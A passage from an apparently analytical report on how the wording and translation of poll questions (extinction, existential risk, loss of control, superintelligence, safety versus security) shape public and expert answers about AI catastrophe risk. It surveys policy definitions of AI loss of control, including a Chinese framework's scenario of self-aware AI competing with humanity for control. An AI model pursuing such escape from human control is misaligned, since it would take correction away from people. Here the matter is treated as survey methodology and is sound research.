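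Japanese *絶滅* (*zetsumetsu*) is a biological term, used in *絶滅危惧種*, the standard term for an endangered species. *滅亡* (*metsubō*) is the fall of a state, a dynasty or a civilisation, such as the fall of the Western Roman Empire, which most Romans survived. On the dictionary meaning alone, a question with *滅亡* should include the collapse of civilisation and so produce a higher figure than one with *絶滅*. The difference may be small, though, because *人類滅亡*, the *滅亡* of humankind, is a stock phrase for doomsday, and many people hearing it will picture everyone dead. A pollster could check this by asking a few dozen people whether anyone is left alive after *人類滅亡*.

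Korean makes the same distinction as Japanese, with *멸종* (*myeoljong*) for species and *멸망* (*myeolmang*) for states and civilisations. The second word has the same Chinese roots as its Japanese counterpart. Pollsters could thus match Japanese and Korean versions closely. Matching either of them to German would be harder, since the German words differ by whether something does the killing, while the Japanese and Korean words differ more by what comes to an end.

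### Arabic, Urdu, Hindi and the word "humanity"

For *aussterben*, Verbformen lists the Arabic *انقراض* (*inqirāḍ*), the ordinary word for the extinction of species, and *يفنى* (*yafnā*), a verb meaning to perish. A translator who wanted to convey that someone does the killing would need another word, such as *إبادة* (*ibāda*), extermination, which Arabic speakers also use for genocide. Hindi has *विलुप्ति* (*vilupti*) for extinction and *विनाश* (*vināś*) for destruction. The same hypotheses apply as in German, with *ibāda* likely to have the strongest effect because it implies that someone is to blame.

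Express News' *63 فیصد امریکی سمجھتے ہیں کہ اے آئی انسانیت کے ختم کرسکتی* (2026), a short Urdu article on the American results, expresses extinction in three ways. The headline uses the everyday verb *ختم کرنا* (*khatm karna*), "to finish", for what AI can do to humanity. The opening sentence describes humans becoming extinct, *ناپید* (*nāpaid*), and the passage on the results uses *معدومیت* (*maʿdūmiyat*), a formal noun for extinction or non-existence. The headline verb would best suit a questionnaire meant for people with little schooling, but it is also the vaguest of the three, because people also use it for finishing a meal or a quarrel. The article also gives the American sample size, 2,064 adults, which other press reports left out.

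The Urdu headline has a further ambiguity because *انسانیت* (*insāniyat*) means both humankind and humaneness, the quality of treating others decently. English "humanity", French *humanité*, Spanish *humanidad* and Hindi *मानवता* (*mānavtā*) have the same double meaning. German uses *Menschheit* for humankind and *Menschlichkeit* for humaneness, and Russian and Chinese also have separate words. Someone who thinks that chatbots are making people colder could therefore sincerely say, in English or French, that AI may destroy humanity, but a German reading *Menschheit* could not give that answer for the same reason.

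If many respondents read the question this way, figures should be higher in English, French and Spanish than in German. Germany's figure was low, as expected, but so was Spain's, even though the Spanish word has both meanings. The ambiguity therefore cannot explain the pattern by itself, and it probably misleads few people in a question about the *risk* of AI destroying humanity. Pollsters can still remove it by writing "the human race" or "all human beings".

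These translations, like the press versions of the answer scale, are not questionnaire wording. Translating the reports back does not recover the English question, because the Chinese and Russian versions suggest "destroy", the Urdu text suggests "extinction" and the French page could mean either.

Checking how "extinction" and "existential" were translated requires the questionnaire in each language, but pollsters often publish only the English. YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025) reports the answers of 1,001 adults in Germany to a series of questions about AI, none of them on extinction. It prints every question in English, so readers cannot check the German wording. For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), an eight-country survey about AI, the researchers and a translation agency settled the translations of key terms in each language before the full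 translation began. A similar list for an extinction poll would fit on less than a page and could be published with the results.

### "Existential" and the fear of losing a living

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its technical sense in 2002. The term covers human extinction and any other event that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. A permanent global tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

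Surveys of specialists follow this usage. The Harvard event survey used the label "existential risk" and asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It adapted the question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI language models from 33 developers the researchers' question.

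Most people have met the word "existential" in contexts other than AI risk. In philosophy it concerns the individual's existence, including freedom, death and whether life has a point. An existential crisis is personal distress over such questions. In English-language news, an "existential threat" is usually one that could destroy a company, an industry or a state. A British newspaper editor who is asked whether AI poses an existential threat might say yes and mean that it will bankrupt the newspaper.

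In German, *Existenz* can mean a person's livelihood. *Existenzangst* is often the fear of being unable to make a living, and an *Existenzgründer* is someone who starts a business. A respondent who sees AI described as an *existenzielle Bedrohung* could easily think of losing their job. This misreading would be hard to detect because many people do expect AI to take jobs. It would probably push German answers up, most strongly among people in threatened occupations. A pollster could look for that pattern, although fear of losing a job may also make people gloomier about AI in general.

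In French and Russian, *existentiel* and *экзистенциальный* tend to suggest philosophy, though politicians in both languages also speak of existential threats to a nation. The words will probably puzzle respondents without much education, leading to more "don't know" answers or more guesses near the middle of the scale.

The literal Chinese translation of "existential risk" is *存在风险* (*cúnzài fēngxiǎn*), but *存在* is also the ordinary verb for "there is". Sputnik's article uses both words in this ordinary sense, in a phrase meaning that the risk exists but is not large. A statement that AI *存在风险* would normally mean only that AI carries some risk, and almost anyone could agree with it. Of the renderings considered here, this one would probably inflate poll figures the most.

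The alternative *生存风险* (*shēngcún fēngxiǎn*), "survival risk", avoids the problem and requires no knowledge of philosophy. But *生存* also appears in phrases about the struggle to make a living, so a careful translator would add *人类*, "human", in front. The term is narrower than Bostrom's "existential risk", which includes a permanent tyranny that humanity survives.

Japanese writers use several terms for "existential risk". *実存的リスク* (*jitsuzonteki risuku*) shares its root with *実存主義*, the word for existentialism. Specialists will recognise the English phrase behind it, but it sounds philosophical and many other people will not know what it means. *存亡リスク* (*sonbō risuku*) is built on a word for surviving or perishing that is used of national emergencies. It is much clearer, but its grave tone may itself increase the risk or concern that respondents report. *生存リスク*, which has the same first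 word as the Chinese term, sounds milder and could refer to one person's chances of survival. The Korean term *실존적 위험* (*siljonjeok wiheom*) has the same philosophical root as the first Japanese term, and probably the same weakness.

*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) argues that the meaning of "risk" depends on local values and beliefs, so survey designers need to understand what the word means in each culture before they write questions about risk.

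Pollsters can avoid most of these difficulties by leaving "existential" out of the questionnaire. Even the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, asked Americans and Dutch people about the most likely causes of extinction by 2100, according to Rethink Priorities (2024). The Harvard survey stated the outcome explicitly when it asked for a probability, but another question asked how much people had heard about AI as "an existential risk to humanity".

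Even when spelled out, the technical sense of "existential" is not equivalent to extinction. Someone who expects humans to survive but be powerless in a world run by machines should give a high answer to the Harvard question and a low one to a question about human extinction.

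## Translating "loss of control", "superintelligence" and "AI safety"

AI policy writers usually call a future in which people survive but no longer steer events "loss of control". The International AI Safety Report (2025), a review of the evidence by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers it among the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. In the report's definition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, such systems end up "outside of anyone's control" and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Both conditions must hold, so a trading program that runs out of control for an hour until its owners switch it off does not qualify.

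A poll question rarely has room to specify both who loses control and how completely. If the source questionnaire contains only "loss of control", the translator has to guess these details.

### Who loses control

Policy texts differ on who loses control. In the French summary of the report's 2024 interim edition, *Rapport scientifique international sur la sécurité de l'IA avancée*, society can no longer restrain the systems. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers refers simply to humans. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* refers to "the human operator", and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) refers to the developers.

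| Text | Who loses control | What they can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2024 | Society | Restrain the systems sufficiently |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Everyone | Control the systems, with no clear way back |
| EU Code of Practice | Humans | Reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Institute for Security and Technology | The human operator | Prevent, limit or undo unwanted outcomes |
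| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* | Developers | Reliably predict or steer a system |

If a criminal gang runs an AI system that no government can stop, the case meets the 2024 definition of "loss of control", because society has failed to restrain the system, but not the 2025 definition, because the gang still controls it. A respondent who reads only "loss of control" could reasonably count the case or leave it out.

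"Loss of control" also covers outcomes that differ greatly in severity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* distinguishes three levels: deviation, which does little harm and is easy to stop; bounded loss of control, which does great harm but which people can still end; and strict loss of control, which does great harm and is hard to end. A respondent might think deviation almost certain in the next ten years, but give bounded loss of control a 20% chance and strict loss of control a 3% chance. She could then answer "very likely" to one translation and "very unlikely" to another without changing her mind. Chin (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argues that individuals and groups can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time. A respondent who understands the phrase as Chin does may be confused by a question that treats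 loss of control as a future event.

Diplomats have sometimes avoided the phrase "loss of control". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government in 2023, refers only to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which could include a chatbot ignoring an instruction. Scientists from China and the West used stronger wording at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice in 2024, warning of "loss of human control". The word "human" rules out a machine losing control of itself, but the phrase could still describe a single user losing control of a machine.

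Grammar can also show or hide who loses control. In the Chinese phrase *人工智能失控* (*réngōng zhìnéng shīkòng*), AI goes out of control and no human is mentioned. The official Chinese summary of the 2025 report uses *失控* as the heading for this risk, but elsewhere it says that *社会* (society) might lose control of AI. In German, *Kontrollverlust der KI* sounds as if the AI loses control, while *Kontrollverlust über die KI* means that people lose control over it. The French translations used *perdre le contrôle de l'IA* in 2024 and *perdre le contrôle sur l'IA* in 2025. Both are clear because society is the subject. If a pollster shortened them to noun phrases, *perte de contrôle de l'IA* would be ambiguous, while *perte de contrôle sur l'IA* would still mean losing control over AI.

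### Chinese: from runaway cars to weapons knowledge

Chinese speakers use *失控* (*shīkòng*, "loss of control") for a skidding car, a riot, an epidemic or a person's temper. In *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual entry from Tsinghua University's research centre CISS, the law professor Li Qiang finds no settled Chinese definition of the term as applied to AI. He distinguishes a first sense, in which a thing stops working according to the rules or to people's wishes, from a second, in which people lose the ability to manage it. The Chinese text applies the first sense to "things (including people and machines)", but the English has only "a system".

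Li then proposes a definition that covers either sense: an AI system is out of control if it does not pursue the goals people intended *or* if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The first condition is much wider than anything in the International AI Safety Report. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice would meet it, but the report's official French summary, Bengio's *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025), classes bad medical advice as a reliability problem, separate from loss of control.

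The glossary also includes a kind of *失控* in which knowledge escapes control, while the AI may be doing exactly what its user asked. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Li quotes, uses the word for extremists obtaining knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons through AI. The International AI Safety Report classes help with biological and chemical attacks as malicious use.

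Even a careful bilingual text can translate a term inaccurately and inconsistently. The Chinese framework calls for strict prevention of *失控风险* ("loss-of-control risks") that threaten human survival, but the English column has "uncontrolled risks". That means risks that nobody is managing, such as fire in a chemical store without an alarm. A few lines later, the same Chinese phrase appears in English as "loss-of-control AI risks". A pollster who used the text as a glossary could end up with either translation.

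If Chinese respondents read *失控* this broadly, they should rate it as more likely than English speakers rate "loss of control", and perhaps as less frightening, since most things that go out of control eventually stop. This is a hypothesis, because an expert's glossary is only indirect evidence of how the public understands a word. The framework also describes a far more dramatic scenario, in which AI becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control, and respondents who have read about it may give a lower estimate of the likelihood.

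### German and French: losing your temper and missing an inspection

*Kontrollverlust* ("loss of control") is an everyday German word for what happens to people who can't stop drinking or gambling, or who fly into a rage. Critics of German migration policy also accuse the state of *Kontrollverlust* at the borders, and in November 2024 the Federal Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Facebook, that *Kontrollverlust* over personal data can by itself count as damage. Germans who hear that AI could lead to *Kontrollverlust* may therefore think of their own screen habits, the state or their private data before they think of humanity. Many people have already lost control of some data, so thinking of private data would probably increase worry.

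*Kontrolle* also often means checking, as in *Fahrkartenkontrolle*, a ticket inspection. A paper from the German parliament (Bundestag, 2025) raises the possibility of AI systems operating "ohne angemessene regulatorische Kontrolle" (without adequate regulatory supervision). Such systems may still obey their owners perfectly. Respondents could therefore read a German version of "outside anyone's control" as a complaint about missing laws, and those who consider AI under-regulated would agree with it for that reason.

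French *contrôle* has the same two senses. Drivers know *perte de contrôle* from accident reports, where it means that a car left the road, but a *contrôle technique* is a car's regular inspection. The 2024 French summary uses *perte de contrôle* for the catastrophic scenario, *contrôles ponctuels* for spot checks on AI models and *contrôleurs indépendants* for outside auditors. Russian *контроль* and Spanish *control* also cover checking, so the ambiguity may affect most of the continental countries in a poll but not the English-speaking ones.

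Japanese has a more technical word, *制御* (*seigyo*), which engineers use for controlling machines and processes. In the Science Council of Japan's translation of a statement by the G7 science academies, "human control" is *人間による制御*, "control by humans". The phrase makes clear that humans are supposed to be in charge and does not suggest inspections. Of the renderings here, it is probably the closest to the technical English sense, although it may sound dry.

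### Superintelligence: praise, fiction or a clever program

Specialists use "superintelligence" for an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports developing it. Pollsters who ask about such a ban in several countries need a term for superintelligence in each language.

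Publishers have translated the title of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in different ways. The German edition is called *Superintelligenz* and the Chinese edition *超级智能* (*chāojí zhìnéng*). The Japanese publisher wrote the English title phonetically, as *スーパーインテリジェンス*, and added a subtitle about *超絶AI* (*chōzetsu* AI). *Chōzetsu* means "transcendent" and is also slang for "insanely good". The Russian publisher dropped the word from the title and called the book *Artificial Intelligence: Stages, Threats, Strategies*.

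In German, *super* on its own is a word of praise, as in *super Idee*. *Superintelligent* can describe a gifted child, so a respondent may picture an unusually good chatbot and see no reason to ban it. The same could happen in French, where *super* is an equally common compliment.

The Chinese term, *超级智能*, has a different weakness, which is that people who have never read about the subject could mistake it for a phone slogan. *智能* means intelligence in "artificial intelligence", but shoppers know it best from *智能手机*, the smartphone, and from smart watches and televisions. *超级* appears in the words for supermarket and supercomputer. The alternative *超人工智能* (*chāo réngōng zhìnéng*), "super artificial intelligence", makes clear that the subject is AI, but its first two characters also spell *超人*, Superman, so readers may misread it at first.

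In Japanese, *超知能* (*chōchinō*) uses the word for intelligence found in *知能指数*, IQ. It suggests a mind with a very high IQ, which is narrower than the technical sense but broadly right. The phonetic version tells a reader who knows no English little, and *スーパー* by itself usually means a supermarket. Koreans have seen *초지능* (*chojineung*) for years in official promotion of the "fourth industrial revolution", which presents it, along with *초연결* ("hyperconnectivity"), as a future benefit.

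Russian *сверхразум* (*sverkhrazum*), by contrast, sounds like a conscious being from a science-fiction novel, because *разум* means reason or mind. A reader might find that more frightening and less believable than a program that scores highly on tests.

A translation of "superintelligence" that understates its meaning would shift answers to different questions in opposite directions. If respondents think the word means a very clever program, more of them will expect it within ten years and fewer will want to ban it. A country's respondents could then seem to expect superintelligence soon and be relaxed about it, when they were thinking of something less powerful.

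The official 2024 Chinese summary translated a related term, "general-purpose AI", as *通用人工智能*. This is also the usual Chinese name for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that can match people in every area. Readers could therefore mistake a statement about existing chatbots for one about AI that nobody had built yet. The 2025 summary mostly uses *通用型人工智能*, "general-type AI", though the older term still appears in a few places.

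### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually distinguish safety (protection from accidents) from security (protection from attackers). The Bletchley Declaration distinguishes "safety" from "cybersecurity" and "food security", but the standard Chinese terms for all three contain *安全* (*ānquán*).

| Language | Usual word for "safety" | What else the word covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | *安全* | Cybersecurity, national security |
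| German | *Sicherheit* | Law and order (*innere Sicherheit*), certainty |
| Russian | *безопасность* | The Federal Security Service, road safety |
| Spanish | *seguridad* | Protection from crime, social security |
| French | *sécurité* or *sûreté* | Policing, road safety |
| Japanese | *安全* or *安全性* | Mainly safety; *セキュリティ* covers cybersecurity |

Officials notice the problem when an English text uses "safety" and "security" together. The Chinese translation of the 2025 report renders "safety and security" as *安全和安保*, but *安保* (*ānbǎo*) makes most people think of security guards. In 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal a change of emphasis. The institute's name in the Chinese summary, *人工智能安全研究所*, could stay the same because *安全* means both "safety" and "security".

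Many Chinese respondents may therefore take a question on *人工智能安全* to be about hackers. A paper from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, calls for a global system of *人工智能安全* and governance. It illustrates the risks with figures from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 incidents between July 2023 and June 2024, and with an estimate of the cost of cybercrime. The term also covers public order. The Tsinghua glossary describes "safety guardrails" that stop data leaks and certain attacks on AI models and keep generated content compliant and controllable. Someone who supports more *安全* in that sense may want stricter filtering of what chatbots write.

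German has no official translation to follow, because the British government published summaries of the 2025 report only in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. The research centre DFKI (2025) left the report's title in English in its press release *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris*. This works for readers who know the field but not for a general sample. Britain and Germany have also issued a joint statement on advanced AI "safety and security", and German could use *Sicherheit* for both words.

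Spanish and Russian, like German, use one word for both "safety" and "security". The trade website eSmartCity (2023) called the Bletchley meeting the *Cumbre sobre Seguridad de la Inteligencia Artificial*, and the official Russian summary has *безопасность* in the title. In much of Latin America, people who name *seguridad* as a national problem mean crime.

French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but they don't correspond neatly to "safety" and "security". In the nuclear industry, *sûreté* means protection from accidents. At an airport, it means protection from terrorists, and *sécurité* means protection from accidents. The International AI Safety Report used *sécurité* in its French title in 2024 and *sûreté* in 2025, but the header on the first page of the 2025 summary still has *sécurité*, and the text uses *en toute sécurité* to describe people enjoying AI's benefits safely. Few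 French respondents will work out a technical distinction that the official translators did not apply consistently.

In Japanese, the difficult word is "security". Japan's foreign ministry translated "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the 2024 Seoul Declaration as *安全、安心で信頼できる*. *安心* (*anshin*) means peace of mind, so it describes how the user feels instead of a property of the system. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024) also paired *安全性* with *安心* in its version of the ministers' statement from the same summit. For the new safety institutes, the foreign ministry wrote "safety" phonetically as *セーフティ*.

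Answers to the Elders poll suggest that people worry more about cyberattacks than about AI in the abstract, so a word that also covers hacking should raise support for government action on "AI safety". Much of that error may cancel out in comparisons between Germany and Spain, but it will not when either country is compared with Britain.

The two ambiguous terms can also appear together. A Chinese translator would naturally render "safe and controllable" as *安全可控* (*ānquán kěkòng*), a phrase Chinese officials have used for years to describe computer systems that foreign suppliers cannot tamper with or cut off. In a question on whether AI should be "safe and controllable", the phrase would imply control by the state and a threat from abroad.

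### One question in two languages

An item based on the 2025 definition might read: "How likely is it that, by 2050, one or more AI systems will come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control?" No published French or Chinese version of this item exists. The table below uses the official summaries' wording of the definition but omits "general-purpose". The author translated the opening, the date and the answer options.

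| English | French | Literal meaning | Chinese | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that | *Quelle est la probabilité que* | what is the probability that | *……的可能性有多大* | how big is the possibility of … |
| by 2050 | *d'ici 2050* | between now and 2050 | *到2050年* | by the year 2050 |
| one or more AI systems | *un ou plusieurs systèmes d'IA* | one or several AI systems | *一个或多个人工智能系统* | one or several AI systems |
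| come to operate outside of | *se mettent à fonctionner en dehors de* | start to function outside | *开始脱离* | begin to break away from |
| anyone's control | *le contrôle de quiconque* | the control of anyone whatsoever | *任何人的控制* | any person's control |
| with no clear path to | *sans moyen clair pour* | without a clear means to | *且没有明确的……途径* | and there is no clear path to |
| regaining control | *reprendre le contrôle* | take back control | *重新掌控* | be in command again |
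| not at all likely | *pas du tout probable* | not at all probable | *完全不可能* | completely impossible |

Both official versions preserve "anyone", so they exclude a system that a criminal still controls. But the French *quiconque* is formal, and *qui que ce soit* would be easier to follow on the telephone. *Contrôle* is a larger problem because it can mean inspection. "Functioning outside anyone's control" can then mean that no authority inspects the system, which a respondent may believe is already true of many AI products.

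The Chinese verb *脱离* (*tuōlí*), "break away from", brings to mind an AI that escapes. China's governance framework uses the same verb in the scenario about self-aware AI. The English wording, "come to operate" outside control, also covers a system that does nothing dramatic, for instance when companies hand over one decision after another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* calls this passive loss of control and attributes it to competition and to trust in AI's judgement.

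The last answer option also differs, because *完全不可能* means "completely impossible", although *不可能* alone can mean "unlikely" in some contexts. A Chinese respondent who puts the chance at one in a thousand could tick "not at all likely" in English but hesitate over the Chinese option. *可能性极小*, "the possibility is extremely small", is a closer match.

Borrowing verbs from the EU's definition avoids most of these problems. The French item could ask about a situation in which *plus personne ne puisse diriger ni arrêter un ou plusieurs systèmes d'IA, sans moyen clair d'y parvenir de nouveau*, "nobody can direct or stop one or more AI systems any more, with no clear means of doing so again". A Chinese equivalent is *任何人都无法再控制或关闭一个或多个人工智能系统，而且没有明确的办法恢复控制*, "nobody can any longer control or shut down one or more AI systems, and there is no clear way to restore control". Both translations are the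 author's own. Both describe people losing an ability, and neither requires the machine to escape. The verbs "stop" and "shut down" also make clear that the question is not about inspections. The English item would need the same change, since "outside of anyone's control" is vaguer than either new version.

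## What wording experiments in one language show

Pollsters can measure the effect of a phrase most cleanly within one language, where translation adds no differences of its own. If swapping one English phrase for another barely changes the answers, a slightly loose Spanish translation probably does little harm. But if the answers change a lot, gaps of seven to ten points between countries may not reflect real differences in opinion.

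Nobody appears to have published a split-sample experiment with the public that compares "extinction" with "catastrophe" in the same question, or compares two names for superintelligence. The closest tests changed other words, changed what people read before the question, or put several extinction questions to AI researchers.

### Robots, jobs and a fifty-year horizon

In an American survey published in 2019, researchers at the University of Oxford asked 2,000 people whether they agreed that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" need careful management, with the term chosen at random for each person. On a scale from −2 (totally disagree) to +2 (totally agree), the averages were 1.49 for AI, 1.46 for AI and robots, and 1.40 for robots. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

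This is mildly reassuring about the "robots / artificial intelligence" option in YouGov's nine-country list. But about 82% of the Americans agreed with the statement, so a different label could not have raised the figure much. Careful management also includes preventing accidents such as a factory robot crushing a worker's hand, and someone could want rules for that while dismissing the idea of robots wiping out humanity.

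The researchers also varied the time frame in a question about whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated. Some respondents saw no time frame, and others saw 10, 20 or 50 years. The average answers were all between −0.52 and −0.67, differences that could again be due to chance. Job losses over 50 years could differ from those over 10, so the similar averages probably mean that many respondents overlooked the time frame.

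People do notice the date when they can compare several. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how likely the human race was to end within various periods, and 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years, compared with 51% within a thousand years. Separate polls, one about extinction "by 2100" and one with no date, might still get similar answers, even though the same person would answer the two questions differently if she saw them together.

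Asking about a more powerful kind of AI lowered support slightly. The 2019 survey asked all 2,000 people whether they supported developing AI, and then whether they supported developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at almost all economically important work. Average support fell by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. If people respond to "superintelligence" in a similar way, a translation that makes it sound like a clever chatbot would raise support only slightly. This is a rough guide, because people who answer both questions in a row may keep their answers consistent.

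### What YouGov changed and what it left alone

YouGov's 2023 experiment on a six-month pause varied only the introduction to the question. All three versions ended by asking whether people would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Support ranged from 57% to 61%, and opposition from 19% to 22%. Translation changes the words of the question itself, which YouGov did not vary.

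The company also asked its extinction question twice in different surroundings. In the first poll, 20,810 adults said how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". They had just answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence, and another that quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics on social media and in the press objected that such a run-up might frighten people. For the second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, YouGov made several changes:

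- It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the pause to after the extinction questions.
- It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause.
- It placed AI among nine possible causes, including asteroids and alien invasion.
- It let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, and asked only the others how concerned they were. One in ten chose "impossible".

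The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% both times. This is the best evidence that the public's answers about AI extinction can stay the same when the context changes. However, the second sample has a margin of error of about three points, and YouGov changed everything at once. Removing the alarming lead-in may have lowered concern while the opening questions about the end of humanity raised it by the same amount. Randomly assigning respondents to four or five groups could have separated those effects.

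### When the narrower question gets the higher answer

Changing which danger the question names seems to matter more. In the second poll, naming AI drew slightly more concern than asking about the end of the human race from any cause, and naming nuclear weapons drew much more. In a later poll, YouGov replaced "AI" with "a technology", and only 41% were concerned, even though AI is a technology. The dates don't explain the lower figure, since YouGov reported that concern about AI had risen after March 2025.

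The same thing happened with specialists, this time in a randomised design. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gave each researcher one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Everyone also estimated the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the wordings and the medians.

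| What might cause or count as the catastrophe | Who got the question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | Random group | 5% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | Random group | 5% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | Random group | 10% |
| "Extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" | Everyone | 5% |

Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could end humanity, so the question about control describes a narrower event than the general one. It should get an equal or lower number, but it got a higher one. The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% looks large partly because people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps as soon as slightly more than half of them choose 10% or above. The averages were closer, at 16.2% among 1,321 people for the general question and 19.4% among 661 people for the question about control.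 If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would usually produce a difference of no more than 2.3 points, so the actual difference of 3.2 points is probably real, though modest.

Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. People judge a specific story more probable than the broader event that contains it, perhaps because they can picture the story. This complicates the predictions about German. By the arithmetic given there, a word that covers more events should produce a higher figure, but a narrower word might also raise the figure if it brings a picture to mind. *Ausrottung* ("extermination") could make the danger easier to believe by making people think of a killer, or it could strike them as absurd. Only an experiment could settle which effect is stronger.

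Medians can also hide how much answers vary with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues report that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A journalist could therefore write "most AI researchers" or "fewer than four in ten" from the same survey.

Wording had a much larger effect on dates. Researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every *task* by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close. Some of the 69-year gap may come from other differences between the questions. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks, and only the question about occupations came after others about particular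 jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Even whether people entered a probability for a given year or a year for a given probability made a twofold difference to the expected wait, which was 17 years in one format and 34 in the other.

AI researchers' answers varied by decades depending on the question. AI Impacts lists this inconsistency as one of the survey's main weaknesses but maintains that the 5% median for extinction or something similar is robust.

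### Questions that take the danger for granted

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that many of them reflect an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that framing questions this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually be better than people at every task, which not every researcher accepts.

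That assumption can inflate a headline figure. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10% chance that they will cause a catastrophe if they do. He puts the overall risk at 5%, but if he is asked to assume the machines will exist, he will correctly answer 10%. A reader who sees only the 10% will think his estimate of the overall risk is twice as high as it is.

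Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. His complaint about clarity is fair, but specifying a mechanism would not necessarily lower the estimates. The question about losing control came closest to specifying one, and it had the highest median.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. On bias, AI Impacts adds that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. It also notes that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit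 in protest, and that researchers who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else.

The last point is the strongest reply to the objection that worried people were more likely to take the survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) seems to conflict with it, because it found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. However, the two surveys measured familiarity differently, and when people answer in round numbers, the median can stay at 5% while the answers around it shift.

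Most of these replies address who answered the survey, while Dietterich objected to what respondents read. The three random versions of the question cannot test his objection because all of them mention extinction. They do avoid assuming that superhuman machines will exist, and a sceptic could always enter zero. But to find out whether mentioning extinction creates some of the belief, AI Impacts would need a group that never sees the word and instead describes in its own words how AI might turn out.

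AI Impacts also concedes that its phrase joins extinction to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in that they had other outcomes in mind. Press reports often shorten the phrase to "extinction" or "wiping out humanity", which makes the finding sound more lethal than the question was. It would be easy to run an experiment that asks one group about extinction and another about disempowerment, and the results would also help translators decide how precise the word for extinction needs to be.

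### What respondents have just read

What respondents read shortly before a question can also affect their answers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophic risks but did not lower concern about immediate harms, which was much higher throughout.

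The second result is evidence against the common worry in AI policy that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems like bias. The first matters more to pollsters. If a few headlines can raise concern in an experiment, frightening questions placed before the extinction item may also raise it, and so may a week of alarming news that appears in one country but not its neighbour.

The style of a text seems to matter less than its content. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about chatbot technology or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got versions with humanlike language, which said that researchers don't understand how models "think". The others got versions edited to refer to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading,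 including one about whether humans might become unable to turn off advanced AI.

The researchers analysed 815 responses after excluding people who failed a reading test. They compared the groups using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they pooled the two technologies, the evidence favoured "no meaningful effect" on loss of control and on all but one of the other outcomes. For the chatbot articles alone, the evidence on loss of control was inconclusive.

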